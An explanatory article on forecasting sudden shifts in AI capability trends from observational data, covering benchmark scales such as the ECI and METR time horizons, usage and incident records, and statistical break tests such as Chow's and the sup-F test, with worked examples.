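# Forecasting sudden shifts in AI capabilities and impacts from observational data

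## What is a discontinuous shift, and which data could show one?

Forecasting sudden shifts in artificial intelligence from observational data means using records of existing AI systems to learn whether their abilities or effects have changed abruptly, and whether anyone could foresee the next abrupt change. Observational data are records of what happened without a researcher assigning anyone to a treatment, such as published test scores, logs of chatbot use, reports of cyberattacks, and job statistics. In an experiment, a researcher randomly assigns some people to get an AI tool and others to go without it. Researchers can't rerun a year with different AI models, so most of the available evidence about AI progress as a whole is observational.

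Interest in discontinuous shifts comes largely from a disagreement about whether AI will improve steadily or in leaps. Governments and firms can watch a steady trend and prepare, but a leap may leave them little time. For this reason, the research group AI Impacts began collecting past cases of abrupt technological progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). A more recent worry is that AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting such a speed-up in test scores. The statistical tools are older and come mostly from medicine and education, where analysts study whether a new law or a school closure changed a trend.

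### Jumps, changes of pace and smooth acceleration

Suppose that a score rises along a straight line, with some scatter around it:

y = a + bt + noise

Here y is the score, t is the time in years, a is the starting score and b is the gain per year. The noise is whatever moves a single score off the line, such as a lucky test run or an odd batch of questions.

A *jump* adds a fixed amount to a series from some date onward, and the series may then grow at its old rate. Let D be 0 before that date and 1 from then on; the trend becomes y = a + bt + jD + noise, where j is the size of the jump. A *change of pace* is a lasting change in the growth rate. It adds an amount that starts at zero and keeps growing: y = a + bt + k(t − t\*)D + noise, where t\* is the date of the change and k is the extra gain per year. A *break* is a date at which the process behind a series changes, by a jump, a change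 of pace or both. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) puts both terms into one equation and calls them the step change and the slope change.

In *smooth acceleration*, the slope rises steadily, as in y = a + bt + qt² + noise, so no date separates an old regime from a new one.

Every series in the table starts at 100 with a gain of 10 points a year and omits the noise. In the last column q is 5/6, and the figures are rounded.

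| Year | Old trend | Jump of 30 in year 3 | Pace doubles in year 3 | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 160 | 130 | 138 |
| 4 | 140 | 170 | 150 | 153 |
| 5 | 150 | 180 | 170 | 171 |
| 6 | 160 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 10 | 200 | 230 | 270 | 283 |

The three altered series all stand at 190 in year 6, so someone with only the first and last readings could not tell them apart. By year 10 they are as much as 53 points apart. The doubled pace and the smooth acceleration are especially hard to separate because they differ by at most 7.5 points in the first six years, which modest noise would hide. Real AI data pose the same problem. The research institute Epoch AI fitted eight curve shapes to four measures of AI capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). A straight line fitted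 three of the measures poorly, but several of the faster-growing curves fitted each of those three well, and Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

Many quantities in AI grow exponentially. A series that runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 gets steeper on an ordinary chart, but it contains no break because it doubles at every step. Analysts therefore often take the logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. On that scale, a jump is a one-time multiplication of the quantity, and a change in slope is a change in its doubling time.

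AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, because points on a test mean little to an outsider. If a score that had been rising by 10 points a year rises by 30 at once, that is a three-year jump. AI Impacts subtracts any time that passed between the two measurements. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure at 600 units, growing by two a year, reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts classifies jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than a hundred as large.

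Because of the subtraction, catching up to the old trend does not count as a jump. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once, the size of the jump is zero. A change of pace barely registers either. In the fourth column of the table, each year after the break brings just one extra year of progress, so no single reading looks dramatic. AI Impacts handles this by judgment. Its researchers keep the old trend after one surprising reading and usually start a new, faster one after two in a row.

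This unit depends on the earlier rate of progress, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. The same 30 points would be a thirty-year jump on a trend of one point a year. A field that already moves fast can therefore make a very large absolute gain and still fall short of the ten-year mark. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst fits to the old trend. AI Impacts calculated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

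### Capability and impact can come apart

Some data series measure what AI systems can do and others measure their effects on the world, and a break in one kind of series can occur without a break in the other.

Smooth progress in capability can have abrupt effects when a task has a threshold. If a job requires a score of 135, a system following the unbroken trend in the table falls short in year 3, when it scores 130, and becomes usable by every employer in year 4, when it scores 140. Use may then go from nothing to a great deal within months, although the score rose by its usual ten points. Computer chess passed through a threshold smoothly. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and the most notable departure from the trend was a jump of four years' worth in 2008.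 During that period, programs went from losing to world champions to beating them.

A capability can also jump without a matching jump in outcomes, because prices, habits, regulation and supply all affect how it is used. Nuclear weapons increased explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost, on evidence it calls weak. Penicillin produced no jump of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis. It is a weaker example, because a brief check by AI Impacts suggested that the effectiveness of treatment had not jumped either. Still, both breakthroughs left a related measure without a clear jump, so the lack of a break in employment data would not show that AI capabilities grew smoothly.

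### Detecting, explaining and predicting

Detecting a shift means establishing that a break occurred and roughly when. Explaining it means identifying what caused it. Predicting it means giving, in advance, a probability that a break of some size will occur within some period. The best-known candidate for a break in AI progress illustrates that success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others.

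Epoch AI reports that from April 2024 the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many tests into one number per model, grew almost twice as fast as before. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. But OpenAI previewed the first widely adopted one, o1, only in September 2024, and Ho and colleagues note that their estimated break falls several months before such models took off. Epoch AI adds that developers made several changes within a few months, including letting models compute for longer on each question and making heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The break in the curve is evidence that growth sped up, but it cannot identify which of these changes was responsible. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that this kind of analysis cannot rule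 out the effects of other events that occurred at about the same time.

Prediction was slightly less successful. Ho and colleagues extended the ECI-style trend from the start of September 2024, and the line was slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date as the hardest case, but a straight line fitted to earlier scores could not have predicted the change.

### The records and their gaps

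**Benchmark scores.** A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests, so new scores arrive at irregular intervals that depend on releases. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Any single benchmark is useful only briefly because, Epoch AI explains, it can't separate models that all score zero or all score 100 percent, and models pass quickly through the range in between. The ECI series in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis combines many benchmarks but begins only in March 2022. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It reaches back further, from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to the educational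 organisation Globaia, though METR regards readings above 16 hours as less reliable. The data have a large gap in subject matter. Programming and mathematics dominate the series that show a speed-up, because a computer can check the answers, and much other work is thinly covered or absent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that questions about the reliability of benchmarks are growing.

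**Usage logs** record what people ask of AI models, and AI companies publish summaries of them. Until recently these summaries were snapshots. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) drew on 5 to 12 February, a week in which Anthropic also released a new model. The sample held one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) replaced the single week with continuous daily sampling, which showed that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Two snapshots taken at those times would have suggested a collapse in tax conversations. The June edition also introduced a new classifier for the output of conversations, and a new classifier can itself cause a sudden change in the data.

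Each company's usage data cover only its own customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs from July 2024 to September 2026 but omits business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates professional and technical use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) has broader coverage because it uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from many developers. It draws on billions of requests, but most of the analysis spans 13 months and the task-type labels begin only in May 2025. None of these data cover models that people run on their own machines. The users also don't resemble the workforce. According to Anthropic, computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 percent of Claude usage but 4 percent of US employment.

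**Incident reports.** Regulators, security agencies, AI developers and volunteer-run databases collect cases of fraud, cyberattacks, accidents and other harm involving AI. An event enters the record only if someone notices it, suspects that AI played a part and reports it. The record misses break-ins that victims never discover and attacks whose methods stay hidden. The count therefore depends on both the number of events and the share that people report. If 1,000 attacks occur every month and the reported share rises from 5 to 15 percent, perhaps after a new disclosure law, the monthly count triples from 50 to 150 even though the attacks haven't changed.

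National statistical offices publish **labour and economic statistics** on a fixed timetable and with long histories. The monthly US count of payroll jobs goes back to 1939, which gives analysts a good idea of how much employment varies without AI. But the statistics generally don't record who used AI for what. A graduate who wasn't hired because software now does the work looks the same in the figures as any other graduate without a job. Researchers therefore compare occupations with more and less *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or has been observed doing. Despite the gap in the statistics, Anthropic expects the effects of its models to show in employment and productivity as much as in its usage logs.

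**Internal company data.** AI developers see their own acceleration first, and outsiders learn of it when a company chooses or is obliged to disclose it. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing is an example of obligatory disclosure. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of the company's own use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. A quantity that doubles every month grows 256-fold in eight months, so the two end points fit steady growth as well as they fit a break. Business Today reported in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* that in March 2026 the hours worked by AI agents at Anthropic passed those worked by its people for the first time. Smooth growth would also produce such a crossing eventually. Outsiders can seldom check such numbers. METR examined internal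 evidence at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, including an index with unreleased models, and concluded, in Globaia's summary, that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

### Many records, few shifts

Even large datasets of this kind can give unreliable estimates of a shift if they cover few dates. Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied Dutch school tests around the pandemic closures, using 321,775 mathematics scores from 42,633 pupils in one cohort. The scores came from only eight dates, three of them after the first closure. In the simplest model, the pupils' rate of learning dropped by 7.34 points per unit of time. Allowing for the second closure reduced the drop to 1.54. Letting the underlying trend curve instead turned it into a rise of 24.78, and making both changes gave a rise of 38.52. All four estimates had small standard errors, the usual gauge of statistical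 uncertainty, because there were so many pupils. In the researchers' simulations, the chance of finding a step depended mostly on the number of pupils, while the chance of finding a change of slope depended mostly on the number of dates.

Usage logs with hourly readings solve the shortage of dates, but there are still too few shifts to study. Estimating how often AI progress changes pace, or learning what tends to happen beforehand, requires several changes of pace to compare, and the capability record contains one or two. Epoch AI places one in April 2024 on the ECI and another in October 2024 on METR's time horizon, but these may well be the same event measured in two ways. If there was one event in about four years, and such events occur at random at a constant average rate, a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one shift in about 160 years to one about every nine months.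 Logging more conversations from the same four years would not narrow that interval.

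## How are AI capabilities measured on one scale, and can the scale create a jump?

The changes in the pace of AI progress that Epoch AI dates to 2024 appear on scales that combine results from tasks of very different difficulty, not in raw test scores. The method of combining results affects the shape of the trend. A change in the trend's slope may therefore come from the models, the tests or the way their results are combined.

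### From many benchmarks to one number

Analysts measure AI capabilities on one scale because any single benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum, within months or a few years.

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability, except where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for it. An S-shaped curve has this property:

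score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50 percent. The slope α depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and models go from failing most of them to passing most of them with a small increase in C.

The table shows two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. Capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for frontier models (those among the most capable at their release).

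| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score if α = 5 | Score if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 1 | −0.55 | 6% | 37% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 94% | 63% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 99.6% | 75% |

On the steeper benchmark, the score rises from 6 to 94 percent in two years and hardly changes in the years before and after. Someone who followed only this benchmark would report a leap followed by a plateau, although capability rose at a constant rate throughout. Scores near the ends are also hard to interpret. At a slope of 5, going from 50 to 51 percent takes about five days of progress, and going from 98 to 99 percent takes about three months. A few faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100 percent, and guessing earns about 25 percent on a test with four options per question.

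To compare models across benchmarks, Ho and colleagues rearrange the formula to ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D), so each score gives the distance between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 5. On the easier one, model X scores 27 percent and model Y scores 88 percent, which puts X 0.2 units below the benchmark's difficulty and Y 0.4 units above it, a gap of 0.6. On the harder one, Y scores 12 percent and model Z scores 50 percent, which puts Z 0.4 units above Y. Z is therefore one unit more capable than X, although they were not tested on the same benchmark.

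The real data are less complete, as Ho and colleagues gathered scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They leave out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would do little to link the benchmarks to each other.

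The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you halve every capability and difficulty and double the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. A one-unit gain in capability then multiplies a model's odds of a right answer on WinoGrande by e, or about 2.7. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the ECI with a different zero and unit, which changes the numbers but not the shape of the trend.

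Capability rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is an empirical finding, because the formula contains no dates and so doesn't force a straight line.

The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. If Epoch AI added many programming tests, developers that concentrate on programming would rise on the index without releasing anything new.

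### Difficulty in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, a unit that outsiders understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. Another 97 range from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are research engineering tasks of eight hours each. The team collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

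Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the formula of Ho and colleagues with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, except that the difficulty comes from a stopwatch instead of the models' own scores. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent success but only about 15 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a β of about 1. With that slope, it would complete a two-hour task about a third of the time.

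A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

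METR calculates its error bars by resampling. It draws a new random set of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and computes the horizon again. It does this thousands of times, and the error bars span the middle 95 percent of the results. METR says they have historically run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, and are wider for recent models.

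The trend is more certain than any single point on it, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days (interval 171 to 249). According to a reply in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant even where their error bars are large.

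But the choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarges the task suite to 228 tasks. The horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 days with the new one, about as much as a modest real speed-up would have reduced it. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The two trends cover slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different range of difficulty.

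### Where the ruler ends

METR needs long tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the others. Even this suite was nearly saturated by February 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

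The error bars grew accordingly. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

At this end of the scale, the estimates also depend heavily on the statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes a test in which the analyst changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited record was strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure had flattened the whole curve to accommodate those failures, which moved the 50 percent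 point to a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

Other reasonable choices lower the figure too. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research engineering tasks. Other curve shapes reduce recent horizons by up to 35 percent. Errors in the human times may inflate the newest figures by a further 30 percent or so, though METR is very unsure of this. Most of these corrections affect the newest models more than older ones. If they are right, they would remove part of any recent acceleration, because an error that grows towards the top of the scale bends the line upwards.

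The ceiling can also hide a jump. A model that could handle 40-hour tasks and one that could handle 400-hour tasks would pass nearly all of the same tests. For example, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview from its score on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. That horizon is far beyond what the suite could confirm.

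How unusual Mythos looked also depended on the scale. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to alarm about the time-horizon result by pointing out that the model was not far off the trend on the ECI, and that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80 percent success. Comparing METR's result with Anthropic's index is further complicated because Anthropic scored the version launched on 7 April and METR tested an earlier one.

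METR has since extended its scale with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success required judgement. METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the scale's range, but they also add another point where it joins old tasks to new ones.

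### A doubling is not always the same gain

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Every doubling of task length therefore adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 4 hours to 8. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. It replaced the straight line with a single curve for all models that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls.

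The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. On average, it predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too uncertain to establish.

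A flat stretch like this can produce a jump by itself, because a small gain in ability is enough to move a model from one end to the other. Frontier models crossed it between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the enlarged suite, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with a horizon of an hour. The reported breaks of 2024 fall between those dates, so the flat stretch is an obvious possible explanation for them.

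Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes this explanation less likely. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption apparently smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart in effect shows general ability on these tasks, labeled in minutes that are less literal than they look. The flat stretch has therefore probably done little to change the shape of the published trend.

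*How to game the METR plot* similarly finds that plain accuracy on HCAST, the part of the suite with the 97 longer tasks, is enough to predict the trend in horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but warn that tasks longer than 30 hours could contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one, and nobody can tell which from the shorter tasks.

### Can the choice of axis create acceleration?

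A broader objection is that the intervals on any scale of this kind may have no meaning. The Mohs scale ranks minerals correctly by hardness, but the step from corundum at 9 to diamond at 10 is far larger than most of the others, so it would be a mistake to compute a rate of change from Mohs numbers. If capability scores also give only an order, saying that AI progress doubled in speed has no definite meaning.

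The ECI's equal intervals come from its formula. If K = e^C, the formula can also be written as score = σ(α(ln K − D)). This version predicts the same score as the original for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour C over K. Yet a model line that gains 0.55 units of C each year multiplies its K by 1.73 each year, so its progress is steady in C but accelerates in K.

The time horizon is close to such a rescaled version of the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85. A steady rise in C of 0.55 units a year therefore means the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year.

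METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026 and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes in March. If every added minute were an equal gain in capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this absurd conclusion, but the analyst who uses it is choosing what counts as an equal step. By stretching some parts of the axis and compressing others, an analyst can turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line, or give it a bend at any date.

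Breaks aren't necessarily arbitrary, because switching from C to K turns a straight line into a smooth curve without a corner. A corner requires a kink in the scale itself, which joining tests can create. Suppose that capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and that an analyst joins an easy test with a true slope of 2 to a hard one with a true slope of 4. The quantity ln(score/(1 − score)) rises by 1.1 a year on the easy test and by 2.2 on the hard one. If the analyst assumes a slope of 2 for both tests, the estimated rate doubles from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year when models move from the easy test to the hard one, although the true rate stays the same.

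Ho and colleagues guard against this by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. This protection depends on enough models being tested on both the easier and the harder benchmarks, and on all benchmarks following the same S-shaped curve. METR's method offers less protection because it fits one slope per model across all tasks. Kwa and colleagues did see a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where the single actions end and the longer tasks begin.

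The same kind of distortion could affect both scales at once. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that METR's speed-up might be an artefact of its coding tasks, and checks this against the ECI, which also sped up in 2024. Agreement between two measures is good evidence if their errors are independent, but these two cover many of the same models, and both rely on harder programming or reasoning problems to separate the newer ones. Reasoning models are particularly strong on such problems. If the harder tests also separate models more sharply, both scales could show a speed-up at about the same time without any change in the overall pace of progress.

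The timing fits this explanation poorly in METR's case. GPT-4 was already past the one-minute seam in March 2023, well over a year before the break that Epoch AI dates to October 2024. A shared artefact is still possible, since other seams may exist, and the two series are not fully independent confirmations.

### Outside units, and conclusions that survive

One reply to the objection is to tie capability to something people already measure, such as hours or money, which gives some statements a clear meaning. For example, "This model completes day-long software tasks of this kind half the time" is either true or false. The date it first became true doesn't depend on whether going from one-day to two-day tasks is as big a step as reaching one-day tasks. An employer or regulator concerned with a particular threshold may need to know only when it is reached.

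Nguyen and Fithian list several conditions for using an outside unit, including that the tasks resemble real work, that the unit means the same thing for every task, and that it predicts difficulty equally well along the whole scale. Human time meets these conditions only partly. When METR took problems from its own software projects, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the length of a task depends on whose time METR counts. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its main suite.

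Growth rates can also differ between sets of tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80 percent success on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The two sets of tasks share a unit, but a break in the trend on one may not appear on the other.

The second reply is to rely on conclusions that hold under any rescaling that keeps models in the same order. Rankings hold by definition, and so does a finding of zero progress. Lags in calendar time and comparisons of speed over the same range also hold. If open models reach a level nine months after the leading models did, the lag is nine months on any such scale. Likewise, a developer that goes from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in half the time another developer took was faster on any such scale.

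The scale can't show that one developer's progress sped up between a lower range and a higher one, because that would require the two ranges to be comparable in size. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress has the same weakness, because it requires extending the old trend along the scale.

Comparing several developers' records can make it easier to distinguish a kink in the scale from a general change of pace, because a kink occurs at a particular level of capability and a change of pace occurs on a particular date. If a second developer trails the leader by a year, a kink bends the leader's line when it reaches that level and the follower's line at the same level a year later. If something speeds up the whole field in April 2024, both lines bend that month at different levels, and no single rescaling can straighten both. Staggered bends would be harder to interpret, since a new training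 method may also take a year to reach the follower.

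## How does a statistical test tell a break in a trend from noise?

A line with a bend fits any set of scores at least as well as a straight line, because the analyst has more numbers to adjust. So noise alone will produce some improvement in fit. To test for a break, the analyst works out how large an improvement noise would usually produce and accepts the bend only if the actual improvement is larger. By convention, the test may report a break in 5 percent of series that have none, an error called a *false alarm*.

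### A date fixed in advance

The simplest case is a date that the analyst chose before seeing the scores, such as the launch of a product. Suppose that an evaluator publishes one score per quarter, that noise moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), and that the underlying pace rises from 8 points a year to 15. The evaluator has six scores from before the change and six from after it, and fits a separate line to each half. The precision of a fitted slope depends on the noise, σ, and on how widely the dates t spread around their average t̄:

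standard error of a slope = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

For six quarterly dates the sum is 1.09, so each slope has a standard error of 2/√1.09, or 1.9 points a year. The difference between the two slopes has a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.7. If the estimated difference is exactly 7, it is 2.6 standard errors from zero. This ratio is the t statistic, and its square, 6.7, is the F statistic.

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. It compares how far the scores lie from one line with how far they lie from two. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

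F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and a single line, and S₂ is the same sum for two lines. Here k is the number of coefficients tested for a change, n is the number of scores, and m is the total number of coefficients fitted. In the example, S₁ is 58.8, S₂ is 32 and n − m is 12 − 4 = 8. For a change in slope alone, k is 1, so F is ((58.8 − 32)/1)/(32/8) = 6.7. This exceeds 5.3, the 5 percent threshold for so few scores, so the evaluator can report a change of pace.

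Chow's original version tests for a change in level and slope together, so k is 2. The example contains no jump, so allowing for one does not improve the fit, and F falls to about 3.4, below the threshold of 4.5. The change in slope is therefore significant when tested alone, but not when tested together with a change in level. An analyst who runs both tests and reports the more significant result has more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

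The example is also a little lucky, because the noise left the estimate equal to the true value. If the noise were redrawn many times, the slope test would detect the same change of pace only about 60 percent of the time. This is the test's *power*, the chance that it detects a break of a given size when there is one.

### Why two more quarters make such a difference

With eight scores on each side instead of six, F rises from 6.7 to 16.

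| Scores on each side | Standard error of the slope difference | t | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 54.7 |

Doubling the window while keeping the same spacing between scores makes the variance of the slope about eight times smaller. The variance is inversely proportional to Σ(t − t̄)², the sum of the squared distances between each score's date and the mean date. For n scores spaced d years apart, this sum is d²n(n² − 1)/12, which is close to d²n³/12. One factor of n comes from having more scores, and the other two come from squaring the distances, which grow with the window. An error of 2 points in a score at the end of a longer window tilts the line less because that score lies further from the middle.

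Testing more often within the same window helps much less. Monthly scores over the same 18 months on each side of the break would triple the number of scores. That would roughly triple F, to about 21, but only if each month's error were independent of the last.

It takes more data to date a break precisely than to detect it. The estimated date, where the two fitted lines cross, has a standard error of about four months with six scores on each side. With eight, the standard error is still about three and a half months, even though the extra half-year more than doubles F.

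### A date found by searching

Analysts rarely choose the date in advance. They usually look at a chart, see where the trend seems to bend and test for a break there. Noise makes every series look bent somewhere, and this procedure selects the place where the apparent bend is largest. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 computing the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest value, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018). This is the sup-F test (from "supremum"). The largest of many values needs a higher threshold than a single value, and Donald Andrews gave the general solution in 1993.

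*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) recalculated the thresholds with ten times as many simulations. The 5 percent threshold for one coefficient is 8.68 if the search leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the series, compared with 3.84 in a long series if the date is fixed in advance. The evaluator's F of 6.7 therefore exceeds the threshold if the date came from a product launch but not if it came from the chart, while an F of 16 exceeds both thresholds.

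The 8.68 is only a guide here. Hansen notes that Andrews's result requires explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time, but in a trend the explanatory variable is time, which only goes up. In *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, Doornik (2022) simulated trending series and fitted a formula to the results. With 15 percent left out at each end, the formula gives a threshold for a change of slope alone of about 6 in a very long series and about 7 with 60 observations. If the level may change too, the threshold is about 13.5 in a long series.

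Doornik's simulations used far more than 12 scores. For a break at a fixed date, having only 12 raises the threshold from 3.8 to 5.3, because the analyst must also estimate the noise from them. The same proportional rise would take Doornik's threshold from 6 to about 8. The evaluator's result of 6.7 is still below that, so using Andrews's figure leads to the right conclusion in this case, though partly by accident.

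It is safer to simulate the threshold for the series being tested. The analyst generates a thousand or more artificial series with the same dates and similar noise but no break, runs the full search on each, and counts how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real data. Hansen did this for a model of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The p-value from Andrews's theory was 0.008, meaning that a series with no break would give so large a statistic less than 1 percent of the time. The simulated p-value was 0.106, which is not significant. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the standard thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables change slowly or the noise varies in size, and that simulated thresholds perform well.

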